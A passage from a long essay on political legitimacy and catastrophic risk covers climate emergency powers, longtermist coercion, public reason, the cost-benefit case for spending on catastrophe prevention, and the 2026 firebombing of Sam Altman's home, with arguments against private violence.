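Nomi Claire Lazar, who has written on the ethics of emergency powers, and Jeremy Wallace, who studies Chinese politics, attack this reasoning in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (January 2025). They distinguish a crisis from an emergency. They compare calling something a crisis to declaring one's love, which anyone can do, and an emergency to a marriage contract, because a declaration by the proper authority changes people's legal powers and duties.

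Lazar and Wallace argue that emergency powers are for dangers that are urgent, sudden and temporary, such as a forest fire that jumps a road. Climate change is urgent, but it is neither sudden nor temporary, and legislatures have time to make laws about it. The real complaint against democracies is that they are unwilling to act, even though they can. Lazar and Wallace think that using emergency powers to get around reluctant voters is a refusal of democracy. They add that one country's turn to authoritarian rule would do little about a global problem. It would also set a precedent, as when the leaders of Germany's Weimar Republic governed so often by emergency decree that the practice seemed normal by the time Hitler used it. On the People Power Politics Podcast, Wallace gave the newer example of President Trump's declaration of an energy emergency. A president who wants more drilling can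 use the same power that activists want for cutting emissions.

In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replied that he had always required emergency powers to be necessary, and had drawn on Lazar's work in saying so. But he denied that an emergency has to be sudden. If scientists found an asteroid that would probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and only decades of work, starting now, could prevent disaster, he thinks that would plainly be an emergency. He also denied wanting rule by experts or a ban on candidates with unorthodox views. The denial is fair, since the 2021 article makes every such measure conditional, but its list of examples makes the misreading understandable.

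Mittiga himself prefers disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, with the legal power to set climate policy. He accepts that some people might see the assemblies' decisions as authoritarian. Ellis (2025), in *A Strange Defense of Climate Democracy*, likewise refuses to choose between existing democracies and autocracy. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace (2025) deny that they were defending institutions as they stand or attacking a straw man.

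The asteroid example shows that a slow danger can be an emergency in the everyday sense, but not that dealing with it would require suspending elections. The hard case is when voters refuse to act. Mittiga mentions Washington State, where voters rejected a charge on carbon in 2018. Three years later the state's legislature passed a law capping emissions, and in 2024 voters decided by a wide margin to keep it. Democracies won't always act in time, but someone who had declared in 2018 that only emergency powers would work in Washington would have been wrong.

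### Democracies, autocracies and emissions

Lazar and Wallace also say that autocracies have a worse climate record than democracies, and that studies cited in Mittiga's own footnotes show this. One, by the political scientist Marina Povitkina, compared carbon dioxide emissions in 144 countries between 1970 and 2011. More democratic countries emitted less, but only where corruption was low. Mittiga answers that no study shows a clear advantage for either kind of government, and that corruption and economic development seem to matter more.

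The results depend heavily on what researchers measure. Suppose a rich democracy cuts its emissions from 15 tonnes per person to 12, while a poor autocracy's emissions rise from 2 tonnes to 4. The democracy has the better trend, but the autocracy still emits less per person. If the democracy made part of its cut by importing steel it used to produce, the figures overstate its progress. Researchers who count climate laws instead of emissions avoid this problem, but a government may not enforce its laws. Official figures may also be false. Lazar and Wallace report that Chinese officials have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose.

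China can be cited for or against autocracy, since it burns more coal than the rest of the world combined but also makes most of the world's solar panels. Nic Cheeseman, who hosted the podcast, warned against picking out one or two successful autocracies, because autocracies' performance varies enormously and most do badly. Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, think the type of government is not the main constraint, since fossil fuel interests can capture policy in both democracies and autocracies. *Crise climática e crise da democracia* (2024), a survey of the research, finds that the evidence does not settle whether democracies are better at cutting emissions.

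Schmidt and Barrett cite a broader measure, an index of how well countries provide for later generations, on which democracies score much higher. But the index covers far more than climate policy, and democracies also tend to be richer, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to elections.

Lazar and Wallace's claim that democracies do better is therefore plausible but unproven. The weak evidence is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to suspend democracy, because Mittiga's own conditions require a reasonable chance of success. Global emissions have risen by more than half since 1992, and the three largest emitters are China, the United States and India. There is no reason in this record to expect unelected governments to do better, even though elected ones have done poorly.

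### How much risk is acceptable

Even if emergency powers worked, someone would have to decide when a country was too unsafe to go on without them. Brinkmann (2025), reviewing Mittiga's 2024 book *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, observes that every society tolerates some crime and disorder. Its citizens have to decide how much is acceptable, and the same is true of climate risk. But acceptability belongs to contingent legitimacy. If citizens have to decide what counts as safe enough, a government can't set their views aside on the ground that safety comes first.

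Mittiga's principle that one must live in order to live well shows that some safety is necessary for everything else, but not that every further gain in safety outranks every loss of freedom. For example, a limit of 30 kilometres an hour on every road would save many lives, yet few people think that a government loses its right to rule by letting people drive faster.

Mittiga can reply that some dangers are beyond reasonable disagreement. His book is about "political catastrophe", a scarcity so extreme that people can meet their basic needs only by denying others theirs. Brinkmann agrees that ordinary morality would break down in such conditions, and that a serious threat of them would justify large departures from the usual rules. But climate change might instead leave people much poorer without destroying the possibility of cooperation. Brinkmann compares the two cases to patients warned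 by a doctor. A patient who will die soon without treatment should do whatever is necessary, while one who faces a somewhat worse life has to weigh the treatment against other things.

Brinkmann also doubts what Mittiga's definition of legitimacy implies about weak states. Bangladesh's government may want to protect its people from rising seas but lack the power to do so. Under that definition, it seems to lose its legitimacy because of a danger that other countries mostly caused.

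### Extending the emergency to the far future

Schmidt and Barrett consider what would follow if longtermists borrowed Mittiga's argument. Under their own stakes-sensitivity argument, high stakes can outweigh legitimacy, but under the borrowed one, high stakes change what legitimacy requires. A government that detained people to protect the far future would then be acting within its rights, rather than overriding its citizens' claims for a greater good.

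Schmidt and Barrett think most theorists would reject this. Many agree that a state can lose legitimacy by behaving badly enough, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. The extension also changes the subject of Mittiga's argument. Foundational legitimacy concerns keeping citizens safe, and a government does not fail to protect people who never come to exist.

Their most serious worry is that the emergency would never end. Suppose a government may use emergency powers whenever a danger threatens at least eight million expected deaths. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the emergency ends when the risk of extinction falls below one in 1,000. If 10¹⁶ future people also count, it lasts until the risk falls below about one in 1.25 billion. Ord estimates natural risk alone at one in 10,000 over the next century, which is 125,000 times that threshold, so even a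 world without nuclear weapons, engineered germs or AI would be in a permanent state of emergency.

Schmidt and Barrett say that longtermists themselves should be alarmed by a government that declares a perpetual emergency, because it could lock in bad values or become a lasting tyranny. Mittiga's conditions offer some protection because they still require a measure to be necessary and likely to work. But the Roman dictatorships he gives as a model of limited power had fixed terms, and the Senate could decline to renew them when the danger had passed. The danger would never pass if it included every small chance of extinction.

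### The German climate ruling

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court protected future people's freedom without declaring an emergency. The country's 2019 Climate Change Act required emissions in 2030 to be at least 55 per cent below their 1990 level. Several groups challenged it as too weak, including children and, as Winter records, people living in Bangladesh and Nepal. The court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that the Act violated fundamental rights because it lacked sufficient detail on how emissions would fall after 2030. The court rejected the other complaints and found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health, as the Ecologic Institute (2021) notes.

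The court started from the premise that nearly everything people do still causes some emissions, so limiting emissions limits freedom. The constitution obliges the state to stop climate change, which leaves Germany a finite budget of further emissions. According to Krämer-Hoppe (2021), in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, the Act would have let the country use nearly all of this budget by 2030. The government's environmental advisers had put the budget at 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. Less than one gigatonne would have been left in 2030, or about two years of emissions at the rate the Act then allowed.

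Parliament would have had to make the remaining cuts almost at once, and the court thought that even severe losses of freedom might then be lawful. The lenient rules of the 2020s therefore already threatened people's freedom in the 2030s, so they had to be proportionate. Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) summarises the principle as a right to a proportional distribution of freedom over time.

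Mittiga also warns that delay makes harsher coercion legitimate later. But the court called for ordinary legislation. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out the later cuts and left the choice of measures to lawmakers. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

The case also rested on the rights of people already alive. A complainant aged 15 in 2021 would be 24 in 2030 and live under the harsher rules. The court held that the state has a duty to protect later generations, but that people not yet born cannot claim rights of their own. The result did not depend on how many people might ever live.

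The ruling depends on a carbon budget that nobody can calculate exactly. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2021), the complainants in one of the cases relied on a figure of 3.465 gigatonnes based on Germany's population, about half the advisers' estimate. Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, also finds weaknesses in the court's idea of a freedom guaranteed over time.

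The ruling did not secure Germany's policy for good either. Parliament loosened the Act in 2024, and the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe and others complained to the court that the change violated their future freedom. In July 2026 the law firm Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026) was still arguing one of these cases. Germany fell six places to 22nd in the 2026 Climate Change Performance Index, according to a country report for Avosetta, a network of environmental lawyers.

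### Long-term liberalism

In *The Freedom of Future People* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt develops the ruling's central idea into a general theory he calls long-term liberalism. He defines freedom as having options that one is actually able to take. People value options because their tastes change, they learn by experiment, and they differ about how to live. This will also be true of people in later centuries, so a liberal who values freedom now should value theirs too.

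Severe warming could remove many more options than a ban on new petrol cars would, including choices about where to live and what to grow. A liberal can therefore support the ban to protect freedom, without deciding that safety or welfare matters more than liberty.

Schmidt recognises that this reasoning might justify too much. Suppose a government could cut the risk of extinction by one in a million by halving the freedom of everyone alive for 40 years. Eight billion people would lose the equivalent of 160 billion years of full freedom. With 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each, the expected gain would be a trillion years, so the restriction would increase total freedom. For people now alive, the expected gain would be only 320,000 years.

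His main reply is that freedom now usually makes freedom later more likely. Institutions tend to persist, and governments that promised a short dictatorship followed by liberation have rarely delivered the liberation. He adds that reducing the risk of catastrophe also makes living people freer, because a person who may soon die is less likely to be able to use their options. That is true, but the gain in freedom is proportional to the reduction in risk. Reducing the risk by one in a million makes each living person about a millionth freer, which would justify only a trivial restriction.

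A better safeguard is Schmidt's distinction between promoting freedom and respecting it. Someone who wants to promote freedom has a reason to bring more free people into existence, which makes the astronomical number of possible future people relevant again. Respecting freedom means not taking it from people who will exist, and involves no duty to create anyone. If the aim is to respect freedom, the case for limiting emissions remains strong, because people will live in the warmer world, but the case for restricting liberty to prevent extinction depends mainly on the people who would die in the extinction.

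## Taxing citizens to protect future generations

Taxes are a much milder form of coercion than detention or surveillance. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley find that the interests of people alive today justify the United States spending far more than it does now to make catastrophe less likely. They also argue that the government should spend far less than strong longtermism would demand, because most citizens would never accept the cost.

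### A package costing $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's figures for the next hundred years, 10 per cent for AI and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics, with his 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war, whether or not humanity would recover from it. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. The remaining 17 per cent, spread evenly over the century, comes to 1.85 per cent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

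Shulman and Thornley's package includes vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, a network that checks wastewater for new germs, research on AI safety, and taking American nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion, or about $120 a year for each American.

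To compare this cost with lives, Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life, which American agencies estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, but Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of its range, about $7 million. They assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years, and discount that benefit by 7 per cent a year.

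| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Assumed cut in the decade's risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years of discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
| Part of that value that goes to Americans alive today (about 80%) | $517 billion |
| Cost of the package | $400 billion |

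The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if only people now living in the United States count. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost, assuming a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

The total risk of 1.85 per cent is not an input to this calculation, but it limits how much risk the package could remove. A cut of 0.1 points is only about a twentieth of Ord's total. Shulman and Thornley support this estimate by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains the claim but is not evidence for it. If the true risk were a tenth of Ord's figure, the package would have to remove about 40 per cent of it to be worth the cost to living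 Americans.

The case for the pandemic measures is much stronger because it doesn't depend on Ord's estimates. One study put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the risk is about 1 per cent a year. Cutting it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures would cost. The government spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

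### Where the spending should stop

Suppose the government also counted 10¹⁶ future people at $7 million each. Spending the whole 2022 federal budget, about $6 trillion, would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one part in twelve billion. If the government counted only living Americans, the same spending would have to cut the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point.

In Shulman and Thornley's examples, a strongly longtermist government might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else, ready to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it going.

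That is mainly a claim about what is feasible, and what voters will accept can change. Shulman and Thornley point out that environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major priority in about sixty years. They mention moral objections to imposing a policy that citizens reject, but do not develop them.

They also argue that longtermists would lose little by stopping at measures that pass the ordinary test, because these include the best measures against extinction and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ escapes, and a 10 per cent chance that an escaped germ ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Whichever is adopted first would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the other would then remove only a quarter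 of a point. This argument is plausible, though someone who multiplies the remaining risk by 10¹⁶ would not consider it small.

Their argument from trust is more persuasive. People who suspect that longtermists would sacrifice them have good reason to keep longtermists out of government, and then even measures everyone wants may fail. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to commit themselves, in private as well as in public, to spending only what citizens are willing to pay. Longtermists may still try to persuade people to pay more. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of distant generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

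### Public reason

Many political philosophers think a coercive law needs more than good results and majority support. According to the public reason view, it must also be justifiable to all reasonable citizens despite their differing values. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version in *Political Liberalism* (1993). His principle of legitimacy holds that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse.

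Rawls calls citizens reasonable if they want to cooperate on fair terms and recognise that honest, careful people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality. Such people disagree because the evidence is complicated and their experiences affect how they weigh it. A government that banned Sunday work because God forbids it would wrong its atheist citizens, even if God does forbid it. But it could impose the same ban to give workers a shared day of rest, because atheists can accept that reason too.

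Langvatn (2016), in *Legitimate, but unjust; just, but illegitimate*, explains that for Rawls, unjust rules may be legitimate and rules we consider more just may be illegitimate. Someone certain that strong longtermism is true could therefore accept that a government has no right to impose it.

Rawls applied the full requirement only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and he thought much tax legislation fell outside those categories. An ordinary vote would probably be enough to justify a tax of $120 a year, but it would not be enough to justify taking away poor people's medical care to pay for underground colonies, because Rawls counted a minimum that covers everyone's basic needs among the essentials.

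The American philosopher Gerald Gaus applied the requirement to coercive laws in general, but did not ask citizens to share reasons. A parent might support a tax to fund pandemic prevention for her children's sake, a Christian out of a duty to care for creation, and a longtermist because of the 10¹⁶ people who might live in the future. On Gaus's view, the tax is justified if each of them has enough reason, given their own values, to prefer it to having no such law.

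This version lets longtermists vote based on their real reasons, but it gives the most reluctant citizen great influence. Suppose the government could set the tax at $50, $120 or $1,000 a year. The longtermist would prefer any of these to no tax, the parent would pay up to $300, and a citizen who distrusts big government would pay up to $60. Only the $50 tax is justified to all three. Gaus softened this result by counting only objections that would survive a fair amount of reflection, so someone who simply dislikes paying has no veto. Critics still think the rule favours small government too heavily.

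### Premises that citizens can share

The argument from astronomical stakes combines premises that almost everyone accepts with others that reasonable people reject.

| Premise | Can a government expect all reasonable citizens to accept it? |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe could kill people now alive, which would be terrible | Yes |
| We should not leave a ruined world to the people who will live after us | Mostly, though they disagree about how much to give up |
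| It is good to create more happy people | No; many think it neither good nor bad |
| A tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a certain harm | No; even specialists in decision theory disagree |
| A given measure would cut the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred million | No; there is no evidence that could settle it |

Schmidt and Barrett suggest that efforts against extinction might be publicly justified because extinction also threatens people now alive. This seems right for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost the average American about $1,200 over the decade and, by their calculation, bring a benefit worth almost $1,600. The average American would therefore not have to accept a loss for the sake of strangers in the distant future. But a poor family may need the $1,200 more than a slightly lower risk of death, so a tax that rises with income would be easier to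 justify to that family than a flat one.

The forecasts are a weaker point. Rawls thought that governments should rely on common sense and uncontroversial science, and Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI is neither. A citizen could reasonably consider it much too high. The pandemic measures avoid this problem because they can rest on the record of past pandemics.

Longtermists can take some encouragement from opinion surveys. Schmidt and Barrett cite one by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter in which most legal professionals and members of the public thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. Shulman and Thornley describe another, which tested whether people agree with Parfit that the gap between near-extinction and extinction is larger than the gap between peace and near-extinction. At first, only 23 per cent judged extinction uniquely bad. The share was 50 per cent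 when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77 per cent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

These answers show that concern for the future is common and that people can be persuaded to care more. They don't show that people would pay much to act on that concern, since agreeing with a survey question is free. And for Rawls and Gaus, even if 77 per cent of citizens believed that extinction is uniquely bad, the other 23 per cent would still be owed a reason they could accept.

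### Citizens who have not been born

Rawls's principle refers to all citizens, which need not mean only the living ones. Andersson (2025), in *Liberal Legitimacy and Future Citizens*, argues that there are good reasons to require governments to justify their power to future citizens too, at least when institutions greatly affect those citizens' interests. Theories of justice like Rawls's raise the same problem. Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, point out that these theories build their principles from beliefs that "we all" share, so the principles depend on whom "we" includes. Uppsala University's *Extending Liberal Legitimacy*, a summary of Andersson's research project, considers including foreigners as well, because one state's actions can greatly change their lives.

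Nobody knows what citizens will believe in 2300, so a government can't check its laws against their opinions. Andersson thinks the dominant interpretation of Rawls cannot deal adequately with future citizens. Andersson's earlier paper, *Freedom, Equality, and Justifiability to All* (2022), offers another interpretation, in which a law is justifiable to all if everyone, as a free and equal person, could accept it. A government could apply that test without predicting anyone's religion or politics.

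If a government must also justify its coercion to future citizens, the case for taxes that protect them from climate change or leaking nuclear waste is stronger. The argument from astronomical stakes gains much less, because people who never come to exist are never citizens, and a government does not owe them a justification for their absence. Future citizens could also object to a permanent surveillance state that they had no chance to refuse, just as they could object to a ruined climate.

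There is also a dispute about whether we rule future people at all. Gosseries, in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, begins from the principle of "no taxation without representation", which gives people a prior say about the laws that bind them, and people born in 2100 cannot have a say today. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, replies that imposing burdens on people is not the same as governing them, because governing requires actual authority, which he thinks the living are unlikely ever to have over later generations. His view is supported by the fact that a parliament in 2100 can repeal our taxes. But no parliament can undo the radioactive contamination of a river by passing a law, and we can wrong people by harming them whether or not we govern them.

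### When democracies make grave mistakes

If voters refused to pay even for measures that would clearly save their own lives, a government might have to choose between democracy and safety. Halstead (2016) argues in *High Stakes Instrumentalism* that nearly all theorists of democracy would have to choose safety. His principle of high-stakes instrumentalism is that if democratic procedures would produce a severe injustice and an undemocratic procedure would avoid it, we ought to use the undemocratic one. Most democracies already let unelected judges overturn some laws that violate basic rights. Halstead counts this as undemocratic because it gives a few people more influence than everyone else.

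Halstead thinks democracies constantly commit severe injustices. His examples include long prison sentences for selling fairly safe drugs, the treatment of animals on factory farms, and inaction on climate change. He thinks the failure to deal with existential risks is probably another. He does not defend the principle, and he is unsure whether better undemocratic procedures exist.

Schmidt and Barrett warn that if the far future always makes the stakes high, every theory of democracy might reduce to the question of which institutions produce the best results. Halstead's definition offers some protection against this. In the version he attributes to most theorists, a very bad outcome is not enough to make an error high-stakes; the error must be a severe injustice, which involves violating people's rights. A government might well commit such an injustice by letting a preventable plague kill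 millions of its citizens. But failing to bring 10¹⁶ people into existence violates nobody's rights, so the astronomical numbers don't raise the stakes on this definition. They would matter in a utilitarian version of the principle, which Halstead mentions and sets aside.

The undemocratic procedure would also have to avoid causing severe injustices. An independent agency that licensed dangerous laboratories might do so, much as central banks set interest rates without a vote, but a government that cancelled elections to raise taxes probably would not.

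### Who defines the risks

Both public reason and cost-benefit analysis require someone to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how likely it is. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small and unrepresentative group has been making these judgments. They say the dominant approach to studying existential risk combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the view that we should explore forms of life beyond the human. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians.

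These values affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity." By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Most people would probably find this strange, and a government that taxed them to prevent such a society would have trouble justifying the tax.

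The complaint is partly about money. The original version, Cremer and Kemp (2021), calculated that Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by two billionaires, had given more than $330 million to work on global catastrophic risks, biosecurity and AI risks, although not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about the paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them. This is one side's account, but fear of losing funding can discourage criticism even if no funder punishes critics.

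Defenders reply that people who care unusually about a neglected problem will always be over-represented among those who study it, just as animal lovers are among those who study animal welfare. Cremer and Kemp accept that being unrepresentative does not make a view false. Defenders add that dominating a small research field is different from dominating a legislature, where many other groups have a say. These are good answers for research but weaker ones for coercive policy, because the researchers' ideas have already reached governments. Cremer and Kemp note that a report by the UN secretary-general mentions existential risks, and that a think tank has passed the researchers' advice to the British government.

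Cremer and Kemp want to study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be, and to let a much wider range of people judge which risks are worth taking. Shulman and Thornley's argument partly meets these aims. Five billion deaths would be a catastrophe on anyone's values, and Shulman and Thornley base the value of a life on what ordinary Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. But they take most of their probabilities from Ord, whose book Cremer and Kemp place within the dominant approach. A government could partly address this by having its own scientists check the estimates and publish their reasons.

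### Measures that survival requires

When the danger to living people is clear, a requirement to satisfy every reasonable citizen doesn't forbid what humanity needs in order to survive. If astronomers showed that an asteroid would hit the Earth in ten years, every reasonable citizen would have a strong reason to accept even a very heavy tax to pay for deflecting it.

The same is probably true if the asteroid would arrive in two hundred years and the work had to start now. Nobody alive today would be killed, but billions of people alive then would be. A citizen can think that creating happy people is neither good nor bad and still think it wrong to let those billions be killed. Rawls also held that each generation owes the next the means to keep just institutions going. These reasons depend on the billions the asteroid would kill, so the government need not mention the 10¹⁶ people who might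 have come after them.

Suppose instead that people gradually stopped having children, and that only compulsory childbearing could prevent extinction. Extinction would then kill nobody and violate nobody's rights. A woman who did not want children could reasonably reject a law that forced her to have them, however many descendants she might have. Public reason would therefore forbid a measure that survival requires. Many people would count that in favour of public reason, and a government could still offer parents money and childcare.

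The most difficult case is a real danger to living people that only a minority recognizes. Suppose a few scientists correctly predict that a new technology will kill everyone, but their argument is complicated and other competent scientists reasonably reject it. Citizens might still agree on modest precautions, since even people who put the risk at 1 per cent have good reasons to support them. But if only a severe and immediate ban would work, a government that respected public reason might let everyone die.

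A defender of public reason could reply that other things matter besides legitimacy, and that a government might be right to impose the ban and answer for it afterwards, much as Walzer thought leaders should after a supreme emergency. That exception is dangerous because mistaken people can feel as certain as people who are right, as Ehrlich did about the famines he predicted for the 1970s.

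## Attacks on AI executives and the case for self-restraint

A private citizen who is certain that a technology will kill everyone might claim the same exception as a government, and act without waiting for the law. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Prosecutors blame a 20-year-old man who had written about human extinction. Leading campaigners against superintelligence condemned violence, but anyone who ranks actions by expected value still has to explain why enormous stakes would not justify it.

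### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

The accused is Daniel Moreno-Gama, from Spring, Texas. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw the firebomb and fled. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The firebomb set an outside gate alight, and nobody was hurt.

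Police say they found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document. Its first part, "Your Last Warning", advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, and included an appeal for others to join him. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he had also written about "our impending extinction". In their summary, prosecutors mention no argument about people who might live in the far future.

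Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and two federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, the Associated Press reported in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. A judge then refused to release him before trial, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill.

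His lawyers say he was suffering from acute psychosis. One of them, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the defendant's hotel and might have helped him. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), a judge on 8 July scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. As of 8 July, no court had tried him on any of the charges.

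Gunfire also struck Altman's home within days of the firebombing, according to a police report in ABC7 San Francisco's *TX man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). Neither incident shows how people who believe in extinction risk usually act. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his defence claims, his case is even weaker evidence of how a healthy person would reason from the same belief.

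### Is violence the rational conclusion?

*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence after the firebombing. A stronger version of the charge is that violence follows rationally from the belief that AI may kill everyone. Suppose that killing one executive would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. One death would then save 8,000 people now alive in expectation. Counting 10¹⁶ future people raises that number to ten billion, but the problem arises even if we count only people now alive.

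People who fear AI usually answer that attacks on AI executives would not reduce the risk. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that a halt to superintelligence would have to apply everywhere, because a machine built in Iceland could kill people in Texas. He adds that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the laboratory, Google would replace him, and if one company failed, others would buy its share of the chips. Preventing 5 per cent of AI research, he thinks, would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity. He compares private violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is.

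One reader objected that the comparison misses how an attacker probably thinks. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but an AI executive has some influence on AI, so an attacker might hope to gain time or frighten other executives. The objection is fair, but Yudkowsky's point about replacement answers most of it, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can hire another chief executive and more guards. He adds that attacks damage the campaign for a treaty, which he thinks is the only thing that could work. He notes that some supporters of faster AI development have taunted their opponents for not being violent, and infers that these supporters expect violence to help their own side.

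Another version of the charge is that people who warn of extinction share the blame when someone acts on the warning. Yudkowsky accepts that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, but thinks they cannot succeed with every disturbed person who hears them. He also points out that a forecast does not become false because someone might use it to argue for violence. Both answers seem right, though they leave leaders responsible for how they talk about particular people, since naming villains is much more likely to encourage violence than warning that a technology is dangerous.

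### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would allow states to destroy an illegal data centre by force. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes this from private violence such as firebombing. In a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources, and people can avoid it by learning and following the rules, such as by paying their taxes. Private violence can come from anyone, for reasons the victim may never learn. Yudkowsky wants the law to forbid everyone on Earth, including Altman, from building superintelligence, and he wants Altman to have nothing to fear except the law.

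He concedes that predictable force can be terribly unjust, as when a law takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest. He claims only that people who live under such a law are better off than people who cannot tell what will get them killed. This is a good reason to prefer laws to vigilantes, even if the vigilantes are right about the danger.

A critic replying to the essay accepted the distinction but denied that it separates states from everyone else. The critic argued that Parliament's force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was breaking. States can also be capricious. In 1976, Indian police rounded up men for sterilisation, and their victims had no reliable way to avoid them. But these examples do little to justify attacking an executive at home, because a lone attacker sets no public rules for the victim to follow and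 nobody reviews the attacker's decision.

### Does violence help a cause?

Yudkowsky also says that movements committed to nonviolence succeed more often, especially in countries with working police. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Max Abrahms, who studies terrorism, examined 28 groups that the United States had listed as terrorist organisations and found that they achieved only 7 per cent of their 42 policy aims.

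These comparisons cannot show that violence caused the failures. People may take up arms when a government is too brutal for peaceful protest, and such governments are harder to defeat by any method. A campaign to regulate an industry in a democracy is also very different from a revolution.

Experiments avoid the first problem by randomly assigning people to read about different kinds of protest. Nima Orazani and colleagues combined such studies in 2021. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary.

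| Protest that people read about | Effect on support for the cause | Range consistent with the data (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | +0.25 | Entirely above zero |
| Violent | −0.04 | −0.19 to +0.12 |

An effect of 0.25 would move a person with the median opinion past about 10 per cent of other people. The measured effect of violence is too close to zero to tell whether it helps or harms a cause. So the experiments show that violence wins a movement less support than peaceful protest would, but not that it makes a cause less popular than doing nothing.

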